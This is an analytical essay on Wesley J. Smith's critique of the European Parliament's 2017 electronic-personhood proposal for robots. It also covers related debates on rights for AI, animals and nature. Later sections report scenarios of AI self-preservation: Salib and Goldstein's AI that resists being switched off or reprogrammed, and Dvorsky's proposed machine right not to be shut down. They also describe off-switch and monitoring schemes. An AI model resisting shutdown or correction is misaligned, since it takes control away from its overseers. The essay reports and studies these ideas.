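# Wesley J. Smith against the European Parliament's proposal for robot electronic personhood

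## Who is Wesley J. Smith, and what did the European Parliament propose?

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, for new rules on who pays when a robot causes harm. One option it wanted the Commission to study was a new legal status under which the most sophisticated autonomous robots might one day become "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they cause. The idea takes up one clause in a resolution of 68 paragraphs, but it drew an open letter of protest from experts. Wesley J. Smith also attacked it in the American magazine National Review as a threat to human rights.

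Smith is an American lawyer and author who writes mainly about bioethics. He chairs the Center on Human Exceptionalism at the Discovery Institute, a conservative think tank in Seattle, and contributes regularly to National Review. Human exceptionalism is his view that human beings have a unique and equal moral worth simply because they are human. On this view, moral worth does not depend on intelligence or any other ability, so a newborn baby has the same worth as a professor, and a machine could not acquire that worth by becoming clever.

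Lawyers use the word "person" more loosely. A natural person is a human being, considered as a holder of legal rights and duties. A legal person is any entity that the law treats as able to hold rights and duties, and the usual example is a company. Suppose a bakery company orders flour and doesn't pay. The miller sues the company and collects from its bank account, and the shareholders normally lose no more than they put in. Being a legal person doesn't imply that the company has feelings or dignity. Legislators give companies this status because one identifiable party that owns property, signs contracts and owes debts is convenient. They also decide which rights the status includes, so a company can own land but cannot marry.

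An "electronic person" could be little more than a registered fund that victims can sue, or it could have a much fuller legal status. Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg social democrat, wrote the proposal as the Parliament's rapporteur (the member in charge of a text). In her *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016), she asked whether robots were natural persons, legal persons, animals or objects, or whether they needed a new category.

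### The problem of who pays

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) describes two existing routes to compensation in its recitals, which give the reasons for its requests. A victim can seek compensation from a particular human, such as the manufacturer, operator, owner or user, who could have foreseen and avoided what the robot did. Or the victim can use the EU's 1985 directive on defective products, which doesn't require proof of fault but does require the victim to prove the damage, a defect, and that the defect caused the damage.

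Members of the Parliament feared that when a robot hurt someone, the ordinary rules would sometimes fail to identify anyone who had to pay. For example, a delivery robot that was built as designed and properly maintained might learn, over months of trips, to cut across a loading yard, and then knock somebody down there. The victim would struggle to show a manufacturing defect, and perhaps no human could have foreseen the shortcut.

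The gap is probably narrower than that suggests. In the same recitals, members accepted that manufacturers, owners and users could already be strictly liable for what a robot does, meaning they must pay for harm without proof of fault. They said only that this "may not be sufficient". A legislature could deal with the loading yard by making the robot's owner strictly liable, without creating a new kind of person. The Parliament's transport committee took a similarly ordinary approach in an opinion attached to Delvaux's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). It wanted to keep the driver's liability unchanged where a driver must still monitor the vehicle, and to adjust the rules where nobody needs to.

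Members did not base the problem on robots having an inner life. They defined a robot's autonomy as the ability to make decisions and carry them out without outside control, and called it "purely technological". Their criteria for a "smart robot" include the absence of biological life and at least a minor physical body, so a chatbot without a body would not qualify. Learning from experience is optional.

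### The options in paragraph 59

In paragraph 59 the Parliament asked the Commission to examine "all possible legal solutions" when it assessed the impact of a future law, and gave six examples:

- (a) compulsory insurance for certain categories of robot, which producers or owners would buy, much as car owners do;
- (b) a compensation fund, which would pay where insurance did not;
- (c) limited liability for a manufacturer, programmer, owner or user who contributes to a fund or joins in buying insurance;
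- (d) a choice between one general fund and a separate fund for each category of robot, and between a one-off fee and regular contributions;
- (e) an EU register, with a number for each robot that would lead anyone dealing with it to the details of its fund;
- (f) "in the long run", a specific legal status, so that at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could be electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they cause.

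Options (b) to (e) already come close to setting up a company, with a fund, an entry in a register, and a cap on what the people behind the robot owe. Option (f) would also make the robot itself a debtor.

The annex, which describes the law the Parliament wanted, is worded more firmly. In it, members called for a compulsory insurance scheme backed by a fund, and for a register of advanced robots. They did not mention electronic persons in its passage on civil liability.

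The Parliament's vote could not make any of this law. Members were using Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the Parliament request a proposal from the Commission but not write one itself. EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) explained after the vote that the Commission did not have to follow the recommendations, but had to give reasons if it refused. Electronic personhood was an item to study in the impact assessment for any law the Commission chose to propose.

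### Three versions of the text

The proposal went through three versions in under nine months, and how strong a critic's case looks depends on the version. Delvaux's draft is dated 31 May 2016. The Committee on Legal Affairs amended it and tabled its report on 27 January 2017, and the full Parliament adopted the resolution on 16 February. The options are in paragraph 31 of the draft and paragraph 59 of the two later texts.

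| Point | Draft, May 2016 | Committee report, January 2017 | Resolution, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance (a) | Compulsory scheme | Compulsory only where relevant and necessary for specific categories | As in the committee report |
| Fund (b) | Pays compensation; may also receive investments, donations and payments made to robots for their services | Pays compensation; no mention of robots' earnings | As in the committee report |
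| Limited liability (c) | Property claims stop at the limit of the fund; other claims do not | Available to those who contribute or insure; no cap in this clause | As in the committee report |
| Type of fund (d) and register (e) | General fund or one per category; public register | Essentially the same | Essentially the same |
| Electronic persons (f) | "Specific rights and obligations", including a duty to make good damage | Duty to make good damage; "in the long run" | As in the committee report |
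| Collective claims (g) | No such clause | A way for consumers to claim together against manufacturers | Clause gone |
| Basis of liability | Strict liability as a rule | Commission to evaluate strict liability against a "risk management approach" | As in the committee report |
| Who is responsible now | No statement that it must be a human | A human and not a robot, "at least at the present stage" | As in the committee report |

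The risk management approach would place liability on whoever is best able to reduce the risk and deal with the consequences, regardless of who was careless.

The committee's biggest changes removed language that came close to describing a machine with earnings and interests of its own. Delvaux's draft had proposed a fund that would not only compensate victims but also carry out financial operations "in the interests of the robot". People might pay a robot for its services, and the money would go into its fund. The draft also referred to robots' "specific rights and obligations". The committee deleted that phrase and the financial operations, but it cut the fund clause so hastily that it left "not only" without a "but also", and the full Parliament adopted the sentence in that state.

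The committee also reversed one of Delvaux's principles. Paragraph 28 of her draft said that the greater a robot's autonomy or capacity to learn, the lower the responsibility of other parties should be. A critic ought to worry about this arrangement most, because the people behind a machine would be liable for less as it became more capable. In paragraph 56 of the committee's version, greater autonomy means greater responsibility for the robot's trainer. Members also added that humans must keep control over intelligent machines at all times. They kept a recital that treats Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as addressed to designers, producers and operators, but removed Delvaux's proviso that this held only "until such time, if ever" that robots became self-aware.

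Even without a general grant of rights, the text the committee left in place would require an electronic person to have at least a few legal capacities, because it would need assets to make good its damage and victims would need some way to bring a claim against it. Members never said which capacities. The text also says that responsibility must lie with a human "at least at the present stage", which leaves room for this to change later. The official minutes, the European Parliament's *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017), record a request to vote on that phrase separately, and the phrase stayed in the text.

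### A worked example of the cap

The clearest version of the limited liability clause is paragraph 31(c) of the draft. People who might otherwise be liable could limit their liability if the robot had a compensation fund, and claims for property damage would be capped at the amount in the fund.

Suppose the delivery robot crashes into a shop, injuring a customer and doing 100,000 euros of damage to the building and stock. The robot's fund holds 60,000 euros.

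The cap applies to the shopkeeper's claim because it concerns property. The shopkeeper can recover at most 60,000 euros, and the other 40,000 falls on the shopkeeper or the shop's own insurer. The customer's claim is for personal injury and isn't capped, so if a court values the injury at 150,000 euros, the customer can claim the full amount, even though the fund contains far less. Delvaux reinforced this in paragraph 26, which ruled out limiting damages for harm other than property damage merely because a non-human agent had caused it.

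The draft doesn't specify where the customer's money comes from, and a working law would need a rule on this. If the injury claim draws on the same 60,000 euros, the shopkeeper may get less than 60,000, or nothing. If it doesn't, an insurer or one of the people behind the robot has to pay the full 150,000.

The later texts drop the cap from clause (c), but clause (e) still mentions limits on a fund's liability for property damage, and paragraph 52 keeps the protection for other kinds of harm. In all three versions, a cap could hurt owners of damaged property and benefit robot manufacturers, programmers, owners and users. The amounts paid would be the same whether or not the robot is a person, since a legislature could attach a capped fund to a machine that remained an ordinary object.

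### Delvaux's case, and the votes

Delvaux's reasons were mostly practical. In the explanatory statement to her draft, she argued that producers and consumers needed legal certainty across the EU. Member states were starting to write different national rules, and she expected these differences to hinder a technology that crosses borders. The draft also cited the interests of European industry, which might otherwise have to follow standards set in countries such as the United States, Japan or China. When the committee approved her report, she said in the European Parliament's press release *Robots* (2017) that Europe urgently needed a legal framework to ensure that robots "are and will remain in the service of humans".

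These are decent arguments for European liability rules but much weaker ones for electronic personhood. Delvaux addressed personhood in one sentence of the explanatory statement, writing that the law must clarify who is responsible for robots' actions and "eventually" robots' own legal capacity or status. When she then gave examples of solutions for the Commission to assess, she named compulsory insurance and a compensation fund but not personhood.

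The Committee on Legal Affairs approved the report on 12 January 2017 by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The plenary vote on 16 February was 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions. EU Reporter and Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* (2017) both give these figures. The Parliament's own procedure summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions, but the minutes of the roll call on the resolution as a whole list 85 abstaining members by name.

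Delvaux won the vote, and the clause on electronic persons passed exactly as the committee had worded it, but she was unhappy because she lost the part about work. The committee report had raised the possibility of a tax on robots' work and of a general basic income. The verbatim record of the European Parliament (2017) shows that, in the debate the day before the vote, she pleaded with members not to kill the discussion of basic income before it had started. The majority rejected the idea, and Agence Europe reported her tweet blaming "the coalition of the right" for refusing an open debate.

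## What did Smith object to, and do the objections hold?

Smith made his case in a short National Review post titled "European Parliament Committee Wants Robot Rights". He responds to the committee vote of 12 January 2017 and mentions no later vote, so he almost certainly wrote the post before the full Parliament voted on 16 February. He doesn't seem to have written about that second vote or the experts' open letter of 2018, though he has continued to argue against rights for AI in general.

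Smith's readers had told him that personhood for computers would never happen, and he cited the vote as proof that it could. He argued that robot rights would undermine human rights and that machines are "mere things" incapable of moral agency. He then asked questions about slavery, voting and murder that he thought showed the idea was ludicrous.

### The superseded draft

The committee had deleted the phrase about rights that Smith quoted as evidence that it "calls for AI robot rights". The phrase comes from Delvaux's draft of May 2016. Smith worked from a story by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, which MacSurfer's *Robot kill switches & legal status* reproduces. RT said the committee had approved a report proposing "electronic persons with specific rights and obligations". Smith repeated this, then quoted the whole clause from the draft, adding his own emphasis.

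Smith had a decent excuse for quoting the draft. Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, reported after the vote that the approved text was not yet public, and that the Parliament's statement suggested it was broadly similar to the draft. The committee tabled its report two weeks later, and until then commentators had little else to quote.

Still, the mistake makes Smith's headline wrong, because the committee hadn't called for robot rights. Even Delvaux's draft only asked the Commission to consider them. His objections to personhood itself mostly still apply, because the committee kept the electronic person, and any legal person can hold rights. The committee also kept the idea of applying electronic personality where robots "interact with third parties independently", though it qualified this with "possibly". That goes beyond accidents and could cover contracts.

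Many others read the vote as Smith did. Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics in Bristol, complained in Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics* (2017) that most news reports had headlined personhood and neglected the rest, including a code of conduct for engineers. Winfield gives no count, but examples are easy to find. The Daily Mail ran three pictures of the Terminator. TechSpot's *The European Union calls for robot rights* said the new status was meant to ensure the rights of advanced AI. IEEE Spectrum, a magazine for engineers, announced "rights for 'smart' robots" under the headline *Building Robots Without Ever Having to Say You're Sorry*.

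Some outlets were more accurate. ABA Journal's headline, *Should robots be civilly liable for damage they cause?*, identified the subject correctly, although the article quoted the same superseded phrase. The Irish Times' *EU report calls for European robotics agency* led with the proposed agency. At the other extreme, The New American's *Man to Machine* described the proposal as "human rights for robots" and quoted Smith's post in support.

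### Would rights for robots weaken human rights?

Smith's main argument takes up one sentence of the post. If robots have rights, he writes, human rights will stop being "objective, inherent, and inalienable" and will come to depend on "perceived individual capacities and capabilities". With the missing steps filled in, it runs:

1. Human rights are secure only if people hold them simply because they are human.
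2. A robot isn't human, so a legislature could give it rights only because of what it can do.
3. If abilities earn rights for robots, consistency requires the same test for people.
4. So rights for robots would make human rights depend on abilities, which some people lack and others lose.

Those who do worst on such a test, such as newborns or patients with advanced dementia, would be at risk. Smith thinks the danger is real because, as he writes in First Things' *AI Machines*, some of the intellectuals who want to treat machines as persons also want to stop treating some humans as persons. His summary of that essay in National Review's *Machines Always Things, Never "Persons"* gives as its "bottom line" that human value would no longer seem intrinsic or unique.

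Less combative writers share part of this worry. In *Robot Rights without Human Frights*, the legal scholar Raffael Fasel agrees that the fear is justified. He thinks the main threat comes from the common scholarly practice of basing AI's entitlements on its individual characteristics, and that basing them on something else could ease the fear. A study for the Parliament's own Legal Affairs Committee, quoted by Out-Law, warned that legal personality for robots risked "tearing down the boundaries between man and machine".

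The best reply is that companies already hold rights, such as the right to own property, and nobody thinks less of newborns as a result. The second step of the argument is therefore false, since a legislature can grant a right for reasons unrelated to the holder's merits. Paragraph 59 singles out "the most sophisticated" robots because members were concerned that a robot's sophistication might leave a victim with nobody to sue, though the phrase sounds like a test of ability.

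Lawyers have long distinguished between the two kinds of person. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, trace the idea of a fictional person to Pope Innocent IV, who used it in about 1250 to explain how a monastery could hold rights. He held that these rights differed in kind from a human being's because a monastery has no soul. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, draw a similar modern distinction between natural persons, whom a state recognises and whose fundamental rights it cannot revoke, and corporate persons, which it creates and may dissolve. An electronic person of the kind in paragraph 59 would plainly be created by the state.

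Smith doesn't mention companies in the post or the First Things essay. He could answer that a company is a group of human beings acting together, so its rights are theirs, while a robot has no members. That distinction is fair, and it makes a robot a stranger sort of legal person than a company, but it doesn't support the claim that human rights would become conditional.

The company comparison also creates a problem for those who use it against Smith, because company rights have grown. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, points out that law develops by analogy and that a plausible case for AI personhood could start from the rights American corporations already have. Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, think this could happen soon. They report that Delaware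 is exploring a business entity run entirely by an AI agent. In *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, a summary of their paper, Hoel (2026) argues that such an agent would inherit the rights companies have accumulated, including the right to spend money on elections. People also find it easier to see a person in an AI than in a company, and an AI can argue for more rights for itself.

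Smith's argument is weak as logic but better as a forecast. Attaching a registered fund to a delivery robot wouldn't by itself change why a baby has rights. But lawmakers who had created electronic persons for convenience might later face pressure to treat them as more than a legal convenience, and nobody has much evidence about how far they would give way.

### Can a machine be a moral agent?

Smith also argues that machines could never be moral agents, that is, beings that can understand right and wrong and be held responsible for their choices. Even the most advanced AI would "merely be the totality of its programming", he writes, whether or not it taught itself. The argument needs more steps than he gives it:

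1. A moral agent must understand right and wrong and choose freely between them.
2. A machine only carries out its programming, and a machine that learns is carrying out a program for learning.
3. So no machine can be a moral agent.
4. Only beings that are moral by nature should have rights.
5. So no machine should have rights.

Smith includes the words "by nature" because newborns can't choose between right and wrong either, and he insists that they have full human worth. He answers that humans are a moral kind of being because, as he writes in "The Case for Human Exceptionalism", only they have duties. Judging by kind protects newborns, but it also requires Smith to show what is wrong with machines as a kind, not just that today's machines follow programs.

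Smith's First Things essay responds to Hutan Ashrafian, who had proposed in the journal Nature a charter protecting AI, modelled on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and to the philosopher Peter Singer and the researcher Agata Sagan, who had argued that robots might one day have feelings. Smith quotes the Stanford physician William Hurlbut, who holds that human consciousness is "grounded in our full embodiment". On this account, thought comes from emotion, memory and body chemistry as well as calculation, so a machine with unlimited processing power would be "just hyper-calculating". Smith adds that humans have free will, and that whether or not humans have souls, a manufactured machine surely would not. He thinks a person could damage an AI but could no more harm it than harm a toaster.

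Embodiment is the best of these reasons, since a reader can accept it without religious belief. Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, draw on phenomenology (the philosophical study of lived experience) and recent cognitive science to reach a similar conclusion, that machines are not the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights. Smith makes his version harder to defend by saying that a machine built with human cells or DNA still wouldn't count, because it would never be an "integrated biological being". He doesn't explain what integration requires or why engineers could never achieve it. His appeal to programming is weaker still. Brains follow physical causes too, so the contrast between them and programmed machines depends on his claim about free will, which he doesn't defend.

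Most of this fails as an objection to the Parliament's proposal, though, because someone can owe compensation without being a moral agent. If a bakery's van runs into a wall, the company pays for the damage, whether or not a company can have a conscience. Moral agency would matter if the Parliament had wanted to blame or punish robots. VICE did tell its readers that a framework was needed "for exercising retribution", but paragraph 59 concerns only making good the damage.

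The same fact supports a simpler objection, which Smith doesn't make, that electronic persons are unnecessary because the law can hold the owner liable. The New American compares the case to a dog bite, for which the owner is liable even though dogs are less predictable than programmed machines. Winfield, a roboticist, took much the same view, calling personhood "the solution to a problem that doesn't exist" and noting that the report's own code of conduct treats humans as the responsible agents.

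Smith also claims more than anyone can currently show when he writes "could never be." Alexander and Simon describe a standing disagreement between researchers who think the right computation would produce a mind in any material and those who think consciousness is necessarily biological. Simon belongs to a group that compared AI with the leading scientific theories of consciousness and found no obvious technical barrier to building systems with the properties those theories associate with consciousness. This does not show that such a system would be conscious. Naaman and Pasquale (2026), in *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness*, argue that no test will settle the matter by itself, because someone must always interpret the result.

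Hoel and Aguirre oppose AI personhood without saying "never", as Smith does. They think it wrong to rule it out merely because machines are made of silicon. They hold that the rights of a natural person depend on a consciousness that is unified, lasts over time, and can feel real pleasure and pain. They argue that current neural networks probably have no consciousness at all because of how engineers build them. Even if a network were conscious, its experience would not be the sort that makes it a person, particularly now that leading systems work as swarms of copies with no single enduring subject. This argument is better than Smith's because evidence could count against it. A machine with a different architecture might meet their criteria, so they also recommend building AI with as little capacity for consciousness as possible.

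Alexander and Simon are much friendlier to AI rights than Smith, but they share some of his views. The capacities they suggest for recognising an AI as a natural person include moral responsibility and the ability to keep promises, and they judge that today's language models don't qualify. They disagree with Smith that being human is required, and reject that view as "speciesist".

Smith sees the risk in granting an AI full rights but not the risk in refusing them. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Debatable AI Persons*, advises against creating any AI whose personhood would be open to serious dispute, because granting it full rights might sacrifice human lives for something with no interests worth the sacrifice, while refusing might do it a grave wrong.

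### Slavery, votes and the off switch

The questions at the end of Smith's post work as a *reductio ad absurdum*, an argument that rejects an idea because of its absurd consequences:

1. A person cannot be someone's property, may own things and vote, and has protection against discrimination, killing and unfair procedure.
2. It would be absurd to give all this to a machine.
3. So a machine cannot be a person.

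The reply is that the first premise describes natural persons, whereas a company is a legal person that shareholders buy and sell every day. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can separate, so an AI might be subject to sanctions without having a vote. The MIT Press Reader's *2020* describes confusing robot rights with human rights as a common mistake in both scholarship and the press. As an example of a narrower right, it cites a proposal by the French lawyers Alain and Jérémy Bensoussan to give household robots a right to privacy to protect the family's data.

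Smith's questions fare differently against the Parliament's three texts.

| Smith's question | Did any version raise it? |
|---|---|
| Would owning, buying and selling robots be slavery? | No. Every version assumes that robots have owners |
| Could robots own property? | Partly. The draft let a robot's fund receive payments for its work |
| Could they vote? | No |
| Would anti-discrimination law protect them? | No. Non-discrimination appears as a principle for the protection of people |
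| Would switching one off be murder? | No. The annex asks designers to build in kill switches |
| Would a robot have a right to due process before decommissioning? | No |

Smith's one well-founded question was about property. The law firm CMS raises the same difficulty in *Do robots have rights?*, since a robot that must pay damages may need assets of its own. An article reproduced by the Genetic Literacy Project says the EU didn't want robots to vote, have a right to life or own property. The article is right about voting and the right to life, but it dismisses the property question too quickly, at least for the draft. Smith was wrong to write that the report "seems to state" that robots would be protected from discrimination. He may have misread the passages in which the Parliament tells designers to respect people's rights.

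Letting AIs vote would be absurd for a practical reason that Smith doesn't give. Hoel points out that anyone can copy an AI, so if each copy had a vote, machines would soon outnumber human voters. The Parliament didn't propose letting robots vote, but Hoel's point is a good reason to exclude political rights from any set of rights that a legislature does give them.

Alexander and Simon give the fullest answer to the objections about murder and due process. They argue that an AI with only a company's legal status raises no difficulty, because governments can already dissolve companies. They therefore consider the hardest case, a future AI that the law recognises as a natural person with a right to go on existing. They ask whether American law would still allow a compulsory off switch for it.

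They distinguish switching an AI off from deleting it. If the operator saves the system's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves) and its current state, it can later resume where it stopped. Suspension therefore restricts its liberty without ending its existence, and unlike a human prisoner, the system doesn't experience the lost time. Courts already let governments restrict human liberty to protect the public, through quarantine or the commitment of dangerous patients, provided that the procedure is fair and the restriction goes no further than necessary.

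They sketch a procedure in which a trusted monitoring AI, not itself a person, suspends a system that shows signs of danger. A board of humans and AI persons then reviews the case, and an agent speaks for the suspended system, which can appeal. The government might have to justify each extension, because a suspension that never ends amounts to deletion.

So even an AI with far more rights than the Parliament contemplated could lawfully be switched off, and Smith's question about murder doesn't refute AI personhood. This answer depends on a saved copy counting as the same individual, which is plausible for a robot that pauses but harder to apply to a language model running as thousands of instances at once. Alexander and Simon also admit that suspending a system for what it might do, before it has done anything, may be the most controversial part of their scheme. Their view also partly supports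 Smith, because they accept that an AI that really was a natural person would be entitled to due process, and that deleting it for good would be equivalent to the death penalty.

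## How does Smith connect robots with rights for animals and nature?

At the end of his 2017 National Review post, Smith described electronic personhood as part of a wider push for "machine, animal, nature, etc." rights, which he called a symptom of "societal decadence". He had been making this connection since at least 2009 and was still making it in December 2025, when his list of things activists want rights for also included plants, rivers and the moon.

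Smith thinks these campaigns share a method. Advocates find a capacity that an animal or a machine seems to share with people, then use that capacity to "bootstrap" the nonhuman into moral equality, as he puts it in First Things. The fear behind his 2017 post is that once moral standing depends on such a capacity, people who lack it will lose their standing.

### The dispute with Singer and Sagan

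Smith worked out much of his position in an argument with Peter Singer and Agata Sagan, whose article on robots ran in the Guardian and the Taipei Times (2009). They wrote that, for the moment, people harming robots was a more realistic worry than robots harming people. They argued that if the human brain is a very complex machine, another complex machine might come to have feelings, and that people's treatment of animals gives little reason to expect them to recognise those feelings. Because new technologies spread quickly, they added, mistreatment could be widespread.

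Singer and Sagan didn't claim that any existing robot was conscious. They suggested judging whether a future robot is conscious by looking at how it was designed. They saw no reason to think so if the designers wrote code only to make it appear conscious, but good reason if they gave it human-like capacities that might incidentally produce consciousness. At that point, they wrote, the movement for robot rights would begin.

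Smith replied the same month with "Robots Will Never be People and Should Never Have Rights" in *First Things*. He objected that people are alive and robots would not be. He added that animals, unlike robots, can feel pain, and that this is why animal welfare laws exist.

In 2010 Singer and Sagan asked in the humanist magazine Free Inquiry how Smith could know that robots would never be conscious. They argued that being alive was not enough to make humans exceptional, and that scientists might one day create living organisms. They suspected a religious motive, because they found it hard to see why no machine could ever be conscious if consciousness arose through chance and evolution.

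In *Singer Versus Smith on "Robot Rights" and Human Exceptionalism*, Smith answered that he had never mentioned religion and thought it irrelevant, though he did bring up the soul in a later essay. His main reply was that engineers would most likely design such machines to mimic consciousness. But Singer and Sagan had already agreed that we would have no reason to think a machine conscious if it was designed only to mimic consciousness. They were asking about machines that were not designed only to do that, and Smith only repeated that the behaviour of these machines would result from their programming.

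Smith also concedes more than he seems to notice in his remark about pain. If people owe animals humane treatment because animals can suffer, a robot that suffered would have a similar claim, even without rights or equal status. Smith can avoid this conclusion only by insisting that no machine could ever feel anything.

### Do the campaigns belong together?

Smith's best evidence comes from transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits. Smith (2012) quoted a list of rights that the transhumanist George Dvorsky had proposed for conscious machines, including the right not to be shut down against their will, to read their own source code and to copy themselves. Dvorsky named human exceptionalism as an obstacle, and wrote that extending personhood beyond humans mattered to animal rights activists as well as transhumanists. A year earlier, Smith (2011) had quoted another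 transhumanist, Munkittrick, in whose view a rights system friendly to transhumans would be in place once parrots, gorillas and dolphins had the rights of a toddler.

Animal advocates have made the same link. Steven Wise led the legal team of the Nonhuman Rights Project, which has gone to court on behalf of chimpanzees and elephants. In *The rise of smart machines puts spotlight on 'robot rights'* (2017), he said that the logic of his case applied to any autonomous entity, living or not.

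Smith didn't invent the alliance. But he was wrong to tell Mind Matters (2022) that AI personhood is "a transhumanist concept" if he meant that it is nothing more. Members of the European Parliament arrived at the idea through accident law, and their reasons don't depend on animal rights.

The arguments for the three kinds of personhood also differ, and Smith's description fits animals best. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes two of the main arguments for animals. Wise argued that some animals have advanced mental abilities, which make them autonomous and give them an interest in liberty. Gary Francione, another animal rights lawyer, bases his argument on sentience, the ability to have good or bad experiences.

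Both men pick out a capacity that animals share with people, but neither argument by itself takes anything away from humans. Someone can think that autonomy entitles a chimpanzee to freedom without thinking that a person who lacks autonomy may be locked up. A newborn would also pass Francione's test. Smith's conclusion follows only if his opponents think that humans have no other basis for their rights, and he believes many do. In First Things' *Rivers Declared to Be "Persons"*, he complains that leading bioethicists deny that the unborn and the cognitively disabled are persons. His argument is a serious one against those bioethicists, but it doesn't work against everyone who wants to free an elephant.

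Rivers hardly fit this description. New Zealand recognised the Whanganui River as a legal person partly because of its spiritual significance to the Māori. Advocates elsewhere argue that nature has value in its own right, or that ordinary environmental law has failed and rivers would be safer if human guardians could go to court on their behalf. None of these arguments threatens newborns, because none makes legal personhood depend on a test that a newborn could fail.

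Some advocates do use language that suggests a mind. In National Review's *Glaciers Are More Than Human Beings* (2026), Smith quotes an article in the journal PLOS Climate that attributes "agency" to glaciers, and he replies that ice has no consciousness. But the agency described in the passage he quotes is the effect of melting ice on what people do and feel, which doesn't require consciousness. The term "more-than-human beings" means beings other than humans, but Smith also jokes about "glacier exceptionalism", as if the term ranked glaciers above people.

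### Smith's case against rights for nature

Smith's long argument against nature rights in Religion & Liberty, *The return of nature worship*, mostly doesn't rely on capacities. He warns that activists could tie up farms, mines, housing and even wind turbines in court for years, because laws like Pittsburgh's let any resident sue on nature's behalf. A river's "right to flow" might also rule out dams, and *Unscientific Nature Rights Mysticism Pushed at Harvard* (Smith, 2025) adds that flood control and electricity could be lost. Smith also says nature rights are unnecessary, because the United States has protected Yellowstone since 1872 without making the Old Faithful geyser a person.

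These ordinary policy objections are better than his argument about capacities because experience can confirm or refute them. So far there is little experience to go on. Liebman counts six countries, about seven tribal nations and fifty US municipalities with some form of rights for nature, and notes that hardly anyone has tested whether these rights can be enforced. A federal court struck down Toledo's version. Smith still thinks too few people take the danger seriously, and in *Using Mild Language to Sell Rights of Nature Radicalism* (2026) he blames this partly on how pleasant the activists sound.

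The point about Yellowstone also applies to robots, since their owners could already be strictly liable, but another of Smith's objections to nature rights does not. He cites the philosopher Carl Cohen, who defines a right as a claim that a moral agent may make, and concludes that anything with rights must be able to take on duties, which a river cannot do. But the Parliament's electronic person was certain to have a duty to make good the damage it caused, if nothing else. Smith could reply that Cohen means moral duties, which a registered fund doesn't give a robot. That reply would make it hard to justify rights for companies, which Smith wants to keep. His essay ends by saying that only human beings and "our associations and enterprises" should have rights and legal standing. This gives the answer about companies that was missing from his 2017 post, but it relies on the people behind the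 company and no longer on moral agency.

### Rights as a way to keep people safe

Zoltan Istvan, a transhumanist writer, thinks it may not matter whether robots deserve rights. In Newsweek's *Why Giving Rights to Robots Might One Day Save Humans*, he adapts Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is a good bet because the possible reward is so large. He argues that an AI might become godlike by the end of this century, and might then show humans mercy if they had treated machines kindly or punish them if they hadn't. Istvan doubts anyone can stop the technology, so he would start granting rights when machines begin to rival human intelligence.

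Smith (2025), in *Robots Should Not Have "Rights"*, first attacks activists' comparison of robots with people who were denied equality in the past. Those denials were wrong, he writes, because "inherent equals were treated as if they were unequal." This is a good reply to anyone who treats the history of slavery or women's suffrage as evidence about robots, because the comparison already assumes that robots are like people in the ways that matter. But Istvan mentions the comparison and then sets it aside. He did ask for equal standing elsewhere, in Cato Unbound's *Becoming Transhuman* (2018), where he hoped the United Nations would extend the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to machine intelligences.

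Istvan's wager depends on a superintelligence being grateful, and he has no good reason to expect that. A superintelligence might not care how people treated earlier machines, or it might resent having been made.

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein make a much stronger argument in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that doesn't depend on gratitude. They consider an AI, conscious or not, that can carry out long plans at least as well as a human and whose goals only partly match its owner's. Under current law it is property. Its owner will want to switch it off or reprogram it, because a system that shares 80 per cent of the owner's goals is worth more than one that shares 40. The AI can foresee this and has reason to resist, which gives humans a reason to strike first.

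Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma. As an invented example, suppose peace is worth 3 to each side and open conflict is worth 1. If only one side attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Attacking is then always better, because it yields 4 instead of 3 against a peaceful opponent and 1 instead of 0 against a hostile one. So both sides attack and get 1 each, when they could have had 3.

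Their remedy is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue when someone wrongs them, as companies can. For example, an AI might develop a cancer cure in exchange for computing power. If years of such trade raised the value of peace from 3 to 10, attacking a peaceful partner for a payoff of 4 would be foolish. With these numbers, it would still be better to attack a partner who was going to attack anyway, so each side would also need some confidence that the other would stay peaceful.

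Salib and Goldstein argue that a bare right not to be shut down wouldn't have this effect, because it creates no new wealth and humans couldn't credibly promise to keep honouring it as AIs grew more capable. Threatening AIs with punishment wouldn't help much either, since an AI that already expects its owner to switch it off has little to lose.

This argument would hold even if Smith were right that machines are "mere things". To answer it, he would have to show that these rights make people less safe. An obvious objection is that an AI powerful enough to take what it wants would have no use for trade. Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI better than people at everything might still leave less valuable work to them, because its time would be worth more elsewhere. That is a decent reason to expect some trade to continue, but it doesn't show that the trade would be worth more to the AI than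 everything it could seize.

### The nonpersonhood statutes

Idaho and Utah have already barred legal personhood for AI, animals and nature. Liebman counted these as the only two nonpersonhood statutes as of April 2026, though legislators in other states had introduced similar bills.

| State | What legislators proposed or passed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, 2020 | Local governments may not grant legal rights to animals, plants, bodies of water or other parts of nature | Passed; does not cover AI and leaves the state free to decide |
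| Idaho, 2022 | "Environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects" cannot receive personhood; companies keep theirs | In force since 1 July 2022 |
| North Dakota, 2023 | A ban covering AI, animals and nature, and also corporations and government bodies | Passed only after legislators replaced the ban with a general definition of "person" |
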